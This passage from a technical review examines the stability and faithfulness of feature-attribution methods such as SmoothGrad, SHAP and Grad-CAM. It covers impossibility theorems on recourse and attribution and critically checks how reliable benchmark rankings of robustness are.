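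With more noise, SmoothGrad's scores approach (0.5, 0.5) for both recordings. These scores are very stable, but they misdescribe the model's local behaviour at both points. They imply that raising the lower sign by 0.004 would raise the risk by 0.002, when the risk wouldn't change at all. They are also the exact gradient of a different model that averages the two signs. If a drug brought one sign down to zero, the average would fall by half, but the larger of the two would stay at about 1. A doctor who saw only (0.5, 0.5) couldn't tell which model was in use. The plain gradient is no better as a forecast of large changes, because it implies that removing x₁ would remove the risk entirely.

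The Shapley value also barely changes, even without smoothing. It divides the rise from 0 to 1 between the two signs. Its stability does not make it less accurate, as long as nobody reads the scores as the effects of small changes.

### What smoothing costs

A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a surrogate model that averages the original model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes smoothing as using such surrogates to trade faithfulness for simpler maps. In the example, the surrogate's output for either recording is about 1.05, not 1.00.

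Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that how robust an explanation can be depends on the model. If the model is robust, its explanations are already robust. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but can also make them less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad. They claim to be the first to introduce this trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already derived a similar one from a quadratic approximation of the model.

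*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) gives upper bounds on how much smoothed saliency maps change when a single training example, rather than the input, is changed, and on how far the smoothed maps are from the unsmoothed ones. As the noise level σ rises, the first bound falls towards zero and the second grows in proportion to σ.

An upper limit on the error can grow even when the error itself does not. For the model f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x, and SmoothGrad also gives 2x at every noise level because the errors on either side of x cancel. Ye and Farnia also define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so the plain gradient has perfect fidelity by definition and smoothing cannot improve on it.

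The results change when faithfulness means how well an explanation predicts the output's response to substantial changes in the input. Yeh and colleagues used this measure in their smoothing experiments. They also prove that modest smoothing reduces the squared prediction error under certain conditions, roughly when the model's response varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation does. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing the plain gradient reduced the error from 4.12 to 1.84 and their maximum sensitivity measure from 0.86 to 0.23.

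Both findings can hold for the same model. If one sign at a time in the first recording moves up or down by 0.1, the plain gradient predicts two of the four output changes exactly and misses the other two by 0.09 each. The smoothed scores of (0.5, 0.5) miss all four, but only by 0.04 or 0.05, which halves the average squared error. If the signs move by 0.004, the gradient is exact every time and smoothing only adds error. An analyst therefore has to decide what size of change the explanation should describe before asking whether smoothing makes it less faithful.

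### Why advice sometimes has to jump

A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, no attribution method can always give such advice and also vary smoothly from one applicant to the next. Their definitions are deliberately generous to the methods:

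1. The user can move from the present input x to any input y within a distance δ, subject to constraints such as not getting younger.
2. A utility function measures what the user gains from the move, and the user is satisfied if the gain reaches a threshold τ.
3. A method is *recourse sensitive* if its scores at x point straight towards some reachable y that would satisfy the user, whenever there is one. The size of the scores doesn't matter. If no reachable y would help, any scores are allowed.
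4. A method is *robust* if its scores change continuously with x. They may change very fast, as long as they never jump.

The theorem applies to any utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the user's move, provided that some move could satisfy a user who isn't yet satisfied. The user must also be free to move along some line of possible inputs longer than δ. For every such utility, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

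The proof idea also applies to a made-up lender that accepts loan terms of up to 20 months or at least 40 months, and rejects everything in between. The score is |term − 30| − 10, and the lender accepts when the score is at least 0. An applicant can change the term by at most 15 months.

At 22 months, an applicant can be accepted only by shortening the loan, because 40 months is out of reach, so the attribution must be negative. At 38 months, the applicant can be accepted only by lengthening it, so the attribution must be positive. If the attribution changes continuously with loan length, it must be zero somewhere between 22 and 38 months, and an applicant there gets no advice. The method must therefore either let the attribution jump or give no advice to someone who could be accepted by changing the loan length in one direction or the other.

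A jump in the advice does little harm here. If the advice switches at 30 months, applicants at 29 and 31 months get opposite instructions, but either instruction would work for both of them, because anyone between 25 and 35 months can reach both accepted ranges.

It's less clear how many users a continuous method would fail. On f(x) = x², where the user wants a higher output, SmoothGrad gives the right direction everywhere except at x = 0, where its score is zero although a move in either direction would help. Integrated Gradients can do much worse. For f(x) = exp(−x²), with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants a lower output, its score is negative everywhere except at 0. Every user with x above δ who follows the score would move left, although only a move to the right would help. However, Integrated Gradients distributes credit, so using its score to choose a direction is arguably a misuse.

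An explanation can still be both robust and useful if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. Each rejected applicant then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly with the applicant and can serve as the explanation. Linear models with one preferred outcome meet this condition. The made-up lender doesn't, because its accepted terms lie in two separate ranges. Fokkema and colleagues show that more general models can avoid the conflict if the nearest satisfactory point is always unique and the set of such points changes continuously, but they expect problems with most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

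Another approach is to list every option instead of choosing one. At 24 months the lender would list only "shorten", and at 26 months it would list "shorten" and "lengthen". The list still changes abruptly when an option appears, but no advice is reversed. When a method can give only one answer, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before robustness. That seems right, because an applicant gains nothing from robust advice that doesn't work.

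### Questions that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a different limit, which has nothing to do with whether explanations are stable. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

- A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
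- A *linear* method, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, scores each feature as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems don't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME.

Users often want to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a given range around its present value, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction. A user might answer such a yes-or-no question by applying a rule to the attribution scores alone. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest success rate on any model where the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is its lowest success rate on any model where the correct answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods, sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1,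 which is what a coin toss achieves.

An example with one feature shows why. The baseline is 0 and the applicant is at x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B's output rises by 1.5 per unit until x = 0.8 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user who sees only the score can't tell which way the output would move.

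The proof generalises this trick. For any model behaviour near the applicant and any score for the feature, there is a model that has both. This requires that the baseline include inputs outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to include such a model. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether trained networks behave like Model B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to worry. First, for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they retrained ten networks on each of several real datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than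 guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test moved one pixel at a time, so it is weak evidence about whether a map can identify an important region.

The plain gradient has one guarantee, which is that over a small enough range it perfectly separates features that matter from features that don't. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping attribution and running the model repeatedly with the feature changed. For example, a lender can check whether more income would help an applicant by entering a higher income.

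*The Attribution Impossibility* misdescribes this work as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Its own theorem is about whether a ranking of features over a whole dataset stays the same when the network is retrained. Suppose income and debt are so closely correlated that one network relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income above debt for the first network and below it for the second, so it can't be stable. Ranking the two features as tied isn't an option if the ranking must also be complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. The core proof is four lines long and assumes only that such a pair of networks exists. Averaging the scores over many retrained networks and reporting ties restores stability, but the result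 describes the training procedure, not the network that rejected the applicant.

### The case for stability

Stability still matters despite these theorems. A doctor can't look inside the network, and mostly judges an explanation by whether it resembles the maps for similar patients. If similar patients get unrelated maps, the doctor can't use earlier maps to predict what the next one should look like, and wrong maps don't stand out from right ones. Subhash and colleagues point out that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs they regard as similar, and can act wrongly when it doesn't.

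Imprecise measurement adds to the problem. The machine could have made many other recordings of the same patient within a few seconds. If the warning signs are accurate only to 0.02, nobody knows whether x₁ or x₂ is larger. "The first sign alone determined the risk" is then true of the recorded numbers but close to arbitrary as a statement about the patient. Kamath and colleagues have similar cases in mind when they argue that the reasons for a predicted credit-card failure shouldn't change much after an imperceptible change in the input.

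A proof by Yeh and colleagues also supports stability. If an explanation changes much faster than the model's output around some input, it must predict the effects of substantial changes badly at some nearby point. In the two recordings, for example, the output stays at 1.00 while the gradient flips, and the gradient misses two of the four changes of 0.1. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones and that their insights should hold across methods. The constant map shows that stability alone is not enough to uncover faithful interpretations.

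The argument works against explanations that vary for no reason, but it is weaker against explanations that jump because the model switches from one feature to another. To learn from explanations, people need a pattern they can discern, and that pattern can include jumps. A doctor who sees many plain-gradient maps of the risk score will notice that the higher sign always gets all the attribution, and so will learn the model's rule. Near the switch, the steadier answer of (0.5, 0.5) suggests that the model averages the two signs.

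### Agreement among several methods

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, offer a philosophical account that asks for more than stability. They propose two criteria, to be applied in order:

1. *Explanation method robustness* applies to each method separately. Similar cases must get similar explanations, and distinct cases must get distinct ones. The same goes for similar and distinct models.
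2. *Explanatory robustness* applies to several methods with the same goal. They must give the same explanation for the same case, and their explanations for distinct cases must differ.

A case here is an input together with the model's output, so two nearly identical scans with opposite diagnoses can count as distinct. The analyst sets the tolerances for "similar" and "distinct" to suit the context and may allow a small probability of exceptions.

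Requiring distinct explanations improves on a stability score alone, because it excludes both the constant map and the procedure that marks the R-peak of every heartbeat. Schuster and Boge treat the weight-randomisation test as a check of this kind.

The argument for requiring agreement between methods draws on the biologist Richard Levins's dictum that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". It depends on the methods making independent errors. Suppose each of two methods highlights the right region for 80% of patients and the R-peak for the rest. If their errors are independent, the methods agree on 68% of patients and are right in 94% of those cases. If both methods make the same errors because they scale their scores by the height of the signal, they agree on every patient but are right only 80% of the time, the same as either method alone.

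Sometimes the agreement between methods follows from algebra alone. Fokkema and colleagues built a model that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give identical maps for this model. When the person and background are equally bright, both maps and the one from Integrated Gradients are blank, so none of them shows the user that darkening the background would get the picture accepted.

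Schuster and Boge recognize this problem and want methods with different sources of error. They suggest that saliency maps, LIME and SHAP qualify at first sight. This is doubtful for LIME and its adaptation KernelSHAP, because both can go wrong when their altered inputs look nothing like real data. Requiring distinct explanations catches agreement between methods that ignore the case or the model, but not between methods that respond to the model and share a bias.

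Methods that work differently can also agree on a misleading answer. In the example with two warning signs, at a tolerance of 0.1, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients agree with each other but fail the requirement for similar explanations. SmoothGrad and the Shapley value meet it at these two points and agree on roughly (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong about small changes at both points. Schuster and Boge could object that SmoothGrad and the Shapley value have different goals. By that reasoning, many disagreements between methods aren't evidence of error either. Yeh and colleagues prove that plain gradients and Shapley values, suitably rescaled, each minimise the same kind of prediction error, but for different changes to the input. When such methods agree, the most likely reason is that the model responds to small and large changes in much the same way. Their agreement is therefore useful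 evidence about the model near this case, but it doesn't show that the methods are reliable.

Schuster and Boge concede that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting their criteria correlates with correct explanations. For now, the criteria are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them.

### Which uses need stability

Explanations must be stable when people apply them beyond the case they came from, as when researchers use a network to study a disease or a hospital teaches staff from a few example maps. Ye and Farnia likewise prioritize stability for discovery and fidelity for debugging. Stability is also required wherever someone could tamper with inputs to make the basis for a model's output look legitimate.

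Enforced stability is a defect when explanations are used for debugging. If an invisible change to the input flips the diagnosis, an explanation that stays the same hides the weakness the developer is looking for. Enforced stability is also a defect for recourse in cases where a method can make its advice vary smoothly with the input only by giving none.

The clinician with one patient needs an explanation that is true of this decision, and also needs to know when a slightly different recording would have had a different explanation. Neither (1, 0) nor (0.5, 0.5) conveys both, but running the model a few more times does. The risk is 0.99 with x₁ set to zero, 1.00 with x₂ set to zero, and 0 with both set to zero, so either sign alone is enough to produce a high risk. An ECG has too many time steps to test every combination, but a hospital could run this check on the two or three regions that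 an attribution map highlights.

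## Tests of whether robustness rankings can be trusted

A robustness ranking can mislead in two ways. The top-ranked method may give poor explanations, or the order may change when someone repeats the comparison on other cases or another model. Either fault can occur without the other. For example, a comparison could put the method with the worst explanations first every time.

### Entering procedures that explain nothing

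A simple way to test whether a high score means a good explanation is to score a method known to be useless. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used 14 metrics to score three such dummy explainers alongside nine real attribution methods, on photographs from ImageNet and small images from CIFAR-10. One dummy gave every pixel a random score. Another was a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using the model. The third was a fixed Gaussian blob, a bright spot in the middle of every map.

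The blob scored best on maximum sensitivity and on average sensitivity, which uses the average change in the map instead of the largest. This is expected because the blob never changes. The edge detector was among the best on the local Lipschitz estimate.

Stassin and colleagues regard only the edge detector's result as a flaw. They reason that a stability measure should rank the blob first because it is a constant map, but should give an edge detector a poor score because it reacts to small changes in the image. They therefore prefer the two sensitivity measures. But the edge detector's score isn't so strange. A Sobel filter only adds and subtracts neighbouring pixels, so a small change in the image can change its output only in proportion, a limit that a network's gradient doesn't have. The blob's first place is the more worrying result for someone choosing an attribution method.

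The weight-randomisation test catches the blob and the edge detector but misses the random map. The sensitivity measures catch the random map, so using both kinds of test excludes all three dummies. Faithfulness metrics were less dependable. None ranked all three dummies poorly on every network and dataset, and two corruption tests ranked the random map well on one network.

Real methods can behave almost like dummies. KernelSHAP got a high kurtosis score on time series because nearly all its explanations were bad. Attention Rollout, which follows a transformer's attention weights back to the input, had a maximum sensitivity of only 0.090 on a vision transformer in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), but its maps were nearly flat.

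### Simulated brain recordings with a known answer

Simulated data allow a more direct check, because the researchers know which signal they put in. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, simulated electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They placed a signal at a chosen point in a model of the head, calculated what each of 62 electrodes would pick up, and added noise at five levels. They then trained convolutional networks on three classification tasks, which tested whether explanations could locate a signal in time, in frequency or on the scalp.

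The researchers compared the maps from 12 attribution methods with the known signal. They then ran the weight-randomisation test and a similar test with networks trained on shuffled labels.

In the scalp task, Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM recovered the known pattern best, followed by Grad-CAM++, FullGrad and LayerCAM. But the maps from ScoreCAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad were also among those that changed least when the researchers randomised the labels or the weights.

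A method could find the right answer while largely ignoring what the network had learned, probably because the electrodes that pick up the signal best also record the most activity. A map that follows recording strength would then match the right answer for any network, trained or not. Recovering a known answer is therefore weak evidence about a method unless the answer differs from what already stands out in the input.

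DeepLIFT did well on both tests in all three tasks, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input. Grad-CAM's maps changed after randomisation, as they should, and located the signal well on the scalp. They located it poorly in time because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Their accuracy also fell faster than that of other methods as noise increased.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal call DeepLIFT "robust", meaning that its maps change when the labels or weights are randomised. This is almost the opposite of the usual sense, so a reader who compared only the abstracts of these studies could easily take the word as evidence that DeepLIFT's maps are stable.

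### Testing the metric itself

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested metrics rather than attribution methods. Since there is no answer key for metrics either, their software, MetaQuantus, checks for two kinds of failure:

- *Noise resilience.* The software adds noise too weak to change the model's prediction. A good metric should give much the same scores and rank the methods in the same order.
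- *Adversary reactivity.* The software adds noise strong enough to change the predicted class, then explains the original class again. A good metric should give clearly worse scores.

Each test has one version with noise in the image and another with noise in the network's weights. For ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues ranked three attribution methods (Saliency, Gradient × Input and GradientSHAP). The table gives the results for both versions as a share of all comparisons.

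| Metric | Method keeps its rank after weak noise | Score gets worse after strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.94 and 0.92 | 0.45 and 0.02 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.92 and 0.90 | 0.43 and 0.50 |
| Pixel flipping (a corruption test) | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.57 and 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.47 and 0.55 |

If three methods are reordered at random, each has a one-in-three chance of keeping its rank. The rankings by faithfulness correlation were therefore no more consistent than chance, while those by the two stability measures were very consistent.

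The stability measures did badly in the second test. In one version, maximum sensitivity got worse in only 2% of comparisons, so in the other 98% the explanations looked at least as stable after the disruption as before. Maximum sensitivity may still be measuring stability correctly, because a badly disrupted network may respond less to its input, and its maps would then hardly change. In that case, users could not tell from stability whether the explanation still made sense.

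MetaQuantus also combines its results into one overall score, which is 0.61 for maximum sensitivity and 0.70 for pixel flipping. These scores are fairly close, so a developer who looked only at them wouldn't learn that one metric is repeatable and the other is better at detecting nonsense.

### Does the same order come back?

Weak noise barely changes an image, so a ranking that holds steady under it may still change from one image to another. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already examined whether faithfulness rankings stay the same across images. They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector separately on each of 10,000 test images.

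Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D₀ / Dₑ

D₀ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from random rankings. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses the test, compares the images to judges who each rank the methods. An alpha of 1 means the judges all agree, and 0 means they agree no more than random rankings would.

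Researchers often consider an alpha below 0.65 unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues found at most 0.48, and this fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods. At 0.37, rankings from different images disagreed 63% as much as random rankings would. When the researchers corrupted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.13, and the best method on average changed from Gradient × Input to DeepSHAP.

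With 10,000 images, the average scores were very precise, so another 10,000 similar images would probably produce the same average ranking. That ranking would still be a poor predictor of which method is best for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied faithfulness on a single network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general law. A benchmark of input stability could report the same statistic with almost no extra computation, since it already has a score for every method on every image.

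#### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. Six of the metrics measure input stability. The data include photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space.

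Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics of the same kind agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For the six stability metrics on images, agreement was significantly better than chance in only about 40% of the tests. The metrics may still have agreed modestly in the other 60%, because six ranks are too few to detect modest agreement. But some disagreements were large, such as for Integrated Gradients, which ranked first of the 17 methods on maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate but between 11th and 13th on the other four metrics.

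Averaging the six ranks doesn't solve the problem. Three of the six come from the relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues, which all start from the same percentage change in the explanation. On images, these three ranks never differ by more than one place for any one method, so the average counts nearly the same result three times. Grad-CAM is ahead of Integrated Gradients when all six ranks are averaged, with an average rank of 6.5 against 8.3. If the three similar measures count as one, Integrated Gradients is slightly ahead, with 6.67 against 6.75.

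#### Other networks and other datasets

Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another, except for Grad-CAM and its relatives, and for layer-wise relevance propagation. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) found less consistency in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They used their benchmark, Meta-Rank, to rank eight attribution methods by corruption tests on six convolutional networks and four datasets. They counted two rankings as strongly correlated if the rank correlation was above 0.8. Only two of 18 comparisons between networks and five of 18 between datasets met this standard.

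The two studies may conflict partly because Klein and colleagues pool results from many settings before ranking the methods, which removes much of the variation, while Duan and colleagues compare individual settings. A correlation of 0.8 is also hard to reach with only eight methods, and Meta-Rank measures faithfulness rather than stability. Still, a hospital uses one network on one kind of data, so variation between settings matters more to it than how steady a pooled ranking is.

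Rankings changed much less during a single training run. Duan and colleagues ranked the methods after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data, and the last three rankings were almost identical. This suggests that training a model a little longer won't change the ranking much. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would stay the same after retraining from another random start, because all four versions came from the same starting weights and the later ones were probably very similar networks.

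### Eleven methods on three networks

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested how far rankings carry over between networks and between ordinary and medical images. They compared 11 attribution methods on three networks:

- ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.
- ViT-Base is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and compares every patch with every other.
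- CLIP is also a vision transformer, but it learned by matching images to their captions.

The 11 datasets were ImageNet and ten from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes CT slices, eye scans, skin photographs, tissue samples and ultrasound. The explanations covered only images that the network had classified correctly.

Kowsar and colleagues ranked each method on six metrics and averaged the ranks. Three of the metrics (insertion, deletion and infidelity) measure faithfulness, and two (PIC and AIC) measure whether a map highlights the relevant region. Only one, maximum sensitivity, measures robustness.

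#### A tie that hides a large difference

On ViT-Base with ImageNet, Grad-CAM tied with a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad at an average rank of 3.33. Their sensitivities were 0.40 and 0.15, where lower is more stable. The published scores give these ranks among the 11 methods:

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 2 |
| Deletion | 4 | 7 |
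| PIC | 1 | 2 |
| AIC | 1 | 2 |
| Infidelity | 5 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Grad-CAM ranks first in every row except sensitivity, where it ranks eighth and the combined method ranks first. Kowsar and colleagues rightly conclude that faithfulness and robustness need separate evaluation, but their overall ranking still mixes them.

The tie also depends on counting one measure twice. PIC is meant to measure the model's confidence as parts of the image are restored, and AIC whether the model classifies the image correctly. Yet their published values are identical for all 11 methods on all three ImageNet networks, so the software probably calculated the same thing twice. Without the duplicate, Grad-CAM's average is 3.8 and the combined method's is 3.6.

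The difference in sensitivity is too large to come from the choice of images. But the scores vary a lot from image to image, with standard deviations of 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for the combined method. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, Grad-CAM is more stable than the combined method on about one image in seven.

#### From first place to nearly last

SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 and did especially well on eye scans, with an average rank of 2.33. It ranked 11th overall on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues call this last place, although their table lists 11 methods and ranks another one 12th. They suggest that averaging over noisy copies of the input removes irregularities from a convolutional network's gradients but does harm in a transformer, where the gradients are already coherent. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

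SmoothGrad's success on eye scans is itself uneven. The group contains two datasets, OCTMNIST (cross-sections of the retina) and RetinaMNIST (photographs of it). The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives SmoothGrad an average rank of 2.00 on the first and 6.17 on the second. These average 4.08 and not 2.33, though SmoothGrad still leads the group. The sensitivities on ResNet-50 are even more striking:

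| Dataset | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| OCTMNIST | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| RetinaMNIST | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Grad-CAM was the least stable of the 11 methods on one dataset and SmoothGrad was the least stable on the other, even though both datasets show the retina and the network design and definition of robustness were the same. Model quality may explain part of the reversal, because the RetinaMNIST model put nearly every image in the same class. Kowsar and colleagues had excluded models with an AUROC below 0.80, but this cutoff doesn't reliably exclude such models. AUROC depends on how a model orders the images, and a model can order them fairly well while giving them all the same label.

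#### A stability score of exactly zero

Occlusion, which slides a square over the image, had a sensitivity of exactly zero with ResNet-50 on eight of the 11 datasets, including ImageNet. Kowsar and colleagues say this is because the sliding square involves no randomness, and they recommend Occlusion in their selection guide for robustness on ResNet-50 with natural images.

The explanation confuses run-to-run stability with input stability. The same sliding square also had a sensitivity of 0.47 on ViT-Base.

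The three datasets with other scores suggest a different reason. Occlusion's average sensitivities on them were 0.061, 0.742 and 0.898, with standard deviations of 0.24, 0.44 and 0.30, which is the spread that would result if every image scored either 0 or 1. A real stability measure should produce many values in between, so this looks like a fault in the calculation or a set of blank maps. On one tissue dataset, Occlusion and a variant of Integrated Gradients both had zero sensitivity and had the same insertion and deletion scores as each other, which is what two blank maps would produce.

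A dummy explainer would have made such scores easier to interpret. The benchmark includes something similar, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths, which Kowsar and colleagues intended as a lower bound. It ranked fifth of 11 for stability on ViT-Base with ImageNet, ahead of Grad-CAM, and third overall on one set of tissue images with ResNet-50.

#### How small a difference matters

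The results also show how noisy the ranking is. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only in how it treats ReLU units, which the standard ViT-Base and CLIP don't use. The two methods should therefore produce the same maps on these networks, and on ImageNet their insertion, deletion and PIC scores are identical. Yet their average ranks differ by 0.33 on ViT-Base and 0.50 on CLIP, so a gap of half a place is not evidence that one method is better than another. On ResNet-50 with tissue and cell images, only 0.05 separates Occlusion, in third place at 4.22, from plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which share first place at 4.17.

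Some of the gaps between the main table and the supplement are much larger. The selection guide recommends SmoothGrad for natural images on CLIP because of its average rank of 2.83, but the supplement gives it 5.50, which puts it fifth. The main table also shows no tie on ViT-Base, where it gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.17 and the combined method 5.17. The supplement's averages are easier to trust in these cases because they follow from the scores printed beside them.

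Kowsar and colleagues treat the difference between the rankings on CLIP and ViT-Base as their most important practical finding. They say that both networks have the same design, with patches 32 pixels wide, so the difference must come from training. But according to the supplement, the ViT-Base model used on ImageNet has patches 16 pixels wide. The medical results come from a different set of models, called MedViT. Differences in patch size or network design could explain some of what they attribute to training.

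The general finding that rankings change with the network and the data is credible. It agrees with Meta-Rank and doesn't depend on any single entry in the tables. Because the selection guide does depend on individual entries, a hospital shouldn't choose a method from it without repeating the test.

### Three verdicts on Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM shows how much a robustness ranking depends on what the researchers did. Three studies from 2026 reach very different verdicts.

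| Study | What changed | How the researchers compared maps | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | The photograph, by rotation, shift, brightness, noise or compression | Average of pattern similarity, rank correlation and top-100 overlap | Most stable of 4 methods |
| Kowsar and colleagues | The photograph, by a small disturbance | Largest distance between maps | On ImageNet: 10th of 11 on ResNet-50, 8th on ViT-Base, 4th on CLIP |
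| Arends and colleagues | The random start of training, for heart recordings | Correlation between maps | Most variable of 12 methods |

The first two studies contradict each other, though both used ImageNet. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM far more stable than Integrated Gradients, while Kowsar and colleagues found Grad-CAM less stable on two of three networks.

#### The definition

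This conflict could come from how the maps are compared. If a broad map highlights 2,500 pixels and a small disturbance lowers all their scores from 0.80 to 0.75, the Euclidean distance between the original and disturbed maps is 0.05 × √2,500 = 2.5, although the same pixels still score highest. If another map highlights a single pixel with a score of 1 and the disturbance moves the highlight to a different pixel, two pixels change by 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.4. The second map is therefore more stable by distance. Top-pixel overlap gives the opposite ranking, because the first map keeps all of its top pixels and the second keeps none.

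Grad-CAM's maps are broad and those of Integrated Gradients are usually scattered, so a distance measure should favour Integrated Gradients and an overlap measure should favour Grad-CAM. LATEC, which applies several definitions of robustness to the same networks and images, supports this. On maximum sensitivity, which is a distance measure, Integrated Gradients ranked first of 17 and Grad-CAM 12th. On Continuity, another measure of input stability, Grad-CAM ranked first and Integrated Gradients 13th. Changing the definition was therefore enough to reverse the order of these two methods.

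The size of the disturbance could also matter, since Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives it an advantage with large movements that it wouldn't have with faint noise.

#### The model

Grad-CAM uses only one layer, usually the last convolutional layer or its nearest equivalent in a transformer. Klein and colleagues suggest that its rank varies between networks because these layers may represent different things. Consistent with this, Kowsar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's rank for stability varied from fourth to tenth.

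The sensitivity of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, varies far more between models than Grad-CAM's does. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports a maximum sensitivity of 0.19 for Grad-CAM++ on a convolutional network and 17.18 on a vision transformer. On another transformer, which compares patches only within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

Results for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ aren't interchangeable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM gives each of the layer's grids a single weight, whereas Grad-CAM++ uses more complicated gradients to set its weights. Repetto and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on medical images, so their results are at best indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

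#### The data and the retraining

The study of heart recordings changed the model rather than the input, so its verdict doesn't contradict the other two.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also partly explain its variable correlations. The correlation between two unrelated maps with eight independent cells each has a standard deviation of about 0.38, because so few cells can easily line up or oppose each other by chance. With 1,000 cells, it is only 0.03. The standard deviation in the ECG study was 0.39, but the close match may be a coincidence, because the number of independent cells in those maps isn't known and the maps weren't all unrelated. Still, coarseness could plausibly make Grad-CAM look stable when a photograph changes and erratic when a network is retrained.

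### What a trustworthy ranking should report

First, the ranking needs an exact definition of robustness. Readers can't check the claim "Grad-CAM is robust", but they can check "Grad-CAM's maps had the highest average rank correlation after a 15-degree rotation, among images that kept their predicted class". The definition should state what changed and by how much, how the researchers compared the maps, and which cases they left out. If the ranking combines several measures, it should also report each one separately, so that readers can see whether nearly identical measures dominate the average.

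Second, a ranking needs confidence intervals computed over cases. The natural way to compare two methods is to take the difference between their scores on each case, then resample the cases many times to see how much the average difference varies. The share of cases on which each method wins is also worth reporting.

An interval that accounts for retraining has to be computed over several networks. Explaining five thousand images on one network gives a narrow interval for that network, but it doesn't show how much the results vary between retrainings. If two methods were equally good, the same one would come out ahead on all of three networks a quarter of the time, and one would be ahead on at least nine of ten networks only about 2% of the time. Three retrainings are therefore too few to establish a ranking, while ten can be enough if one method is ahead on nearly all of them.

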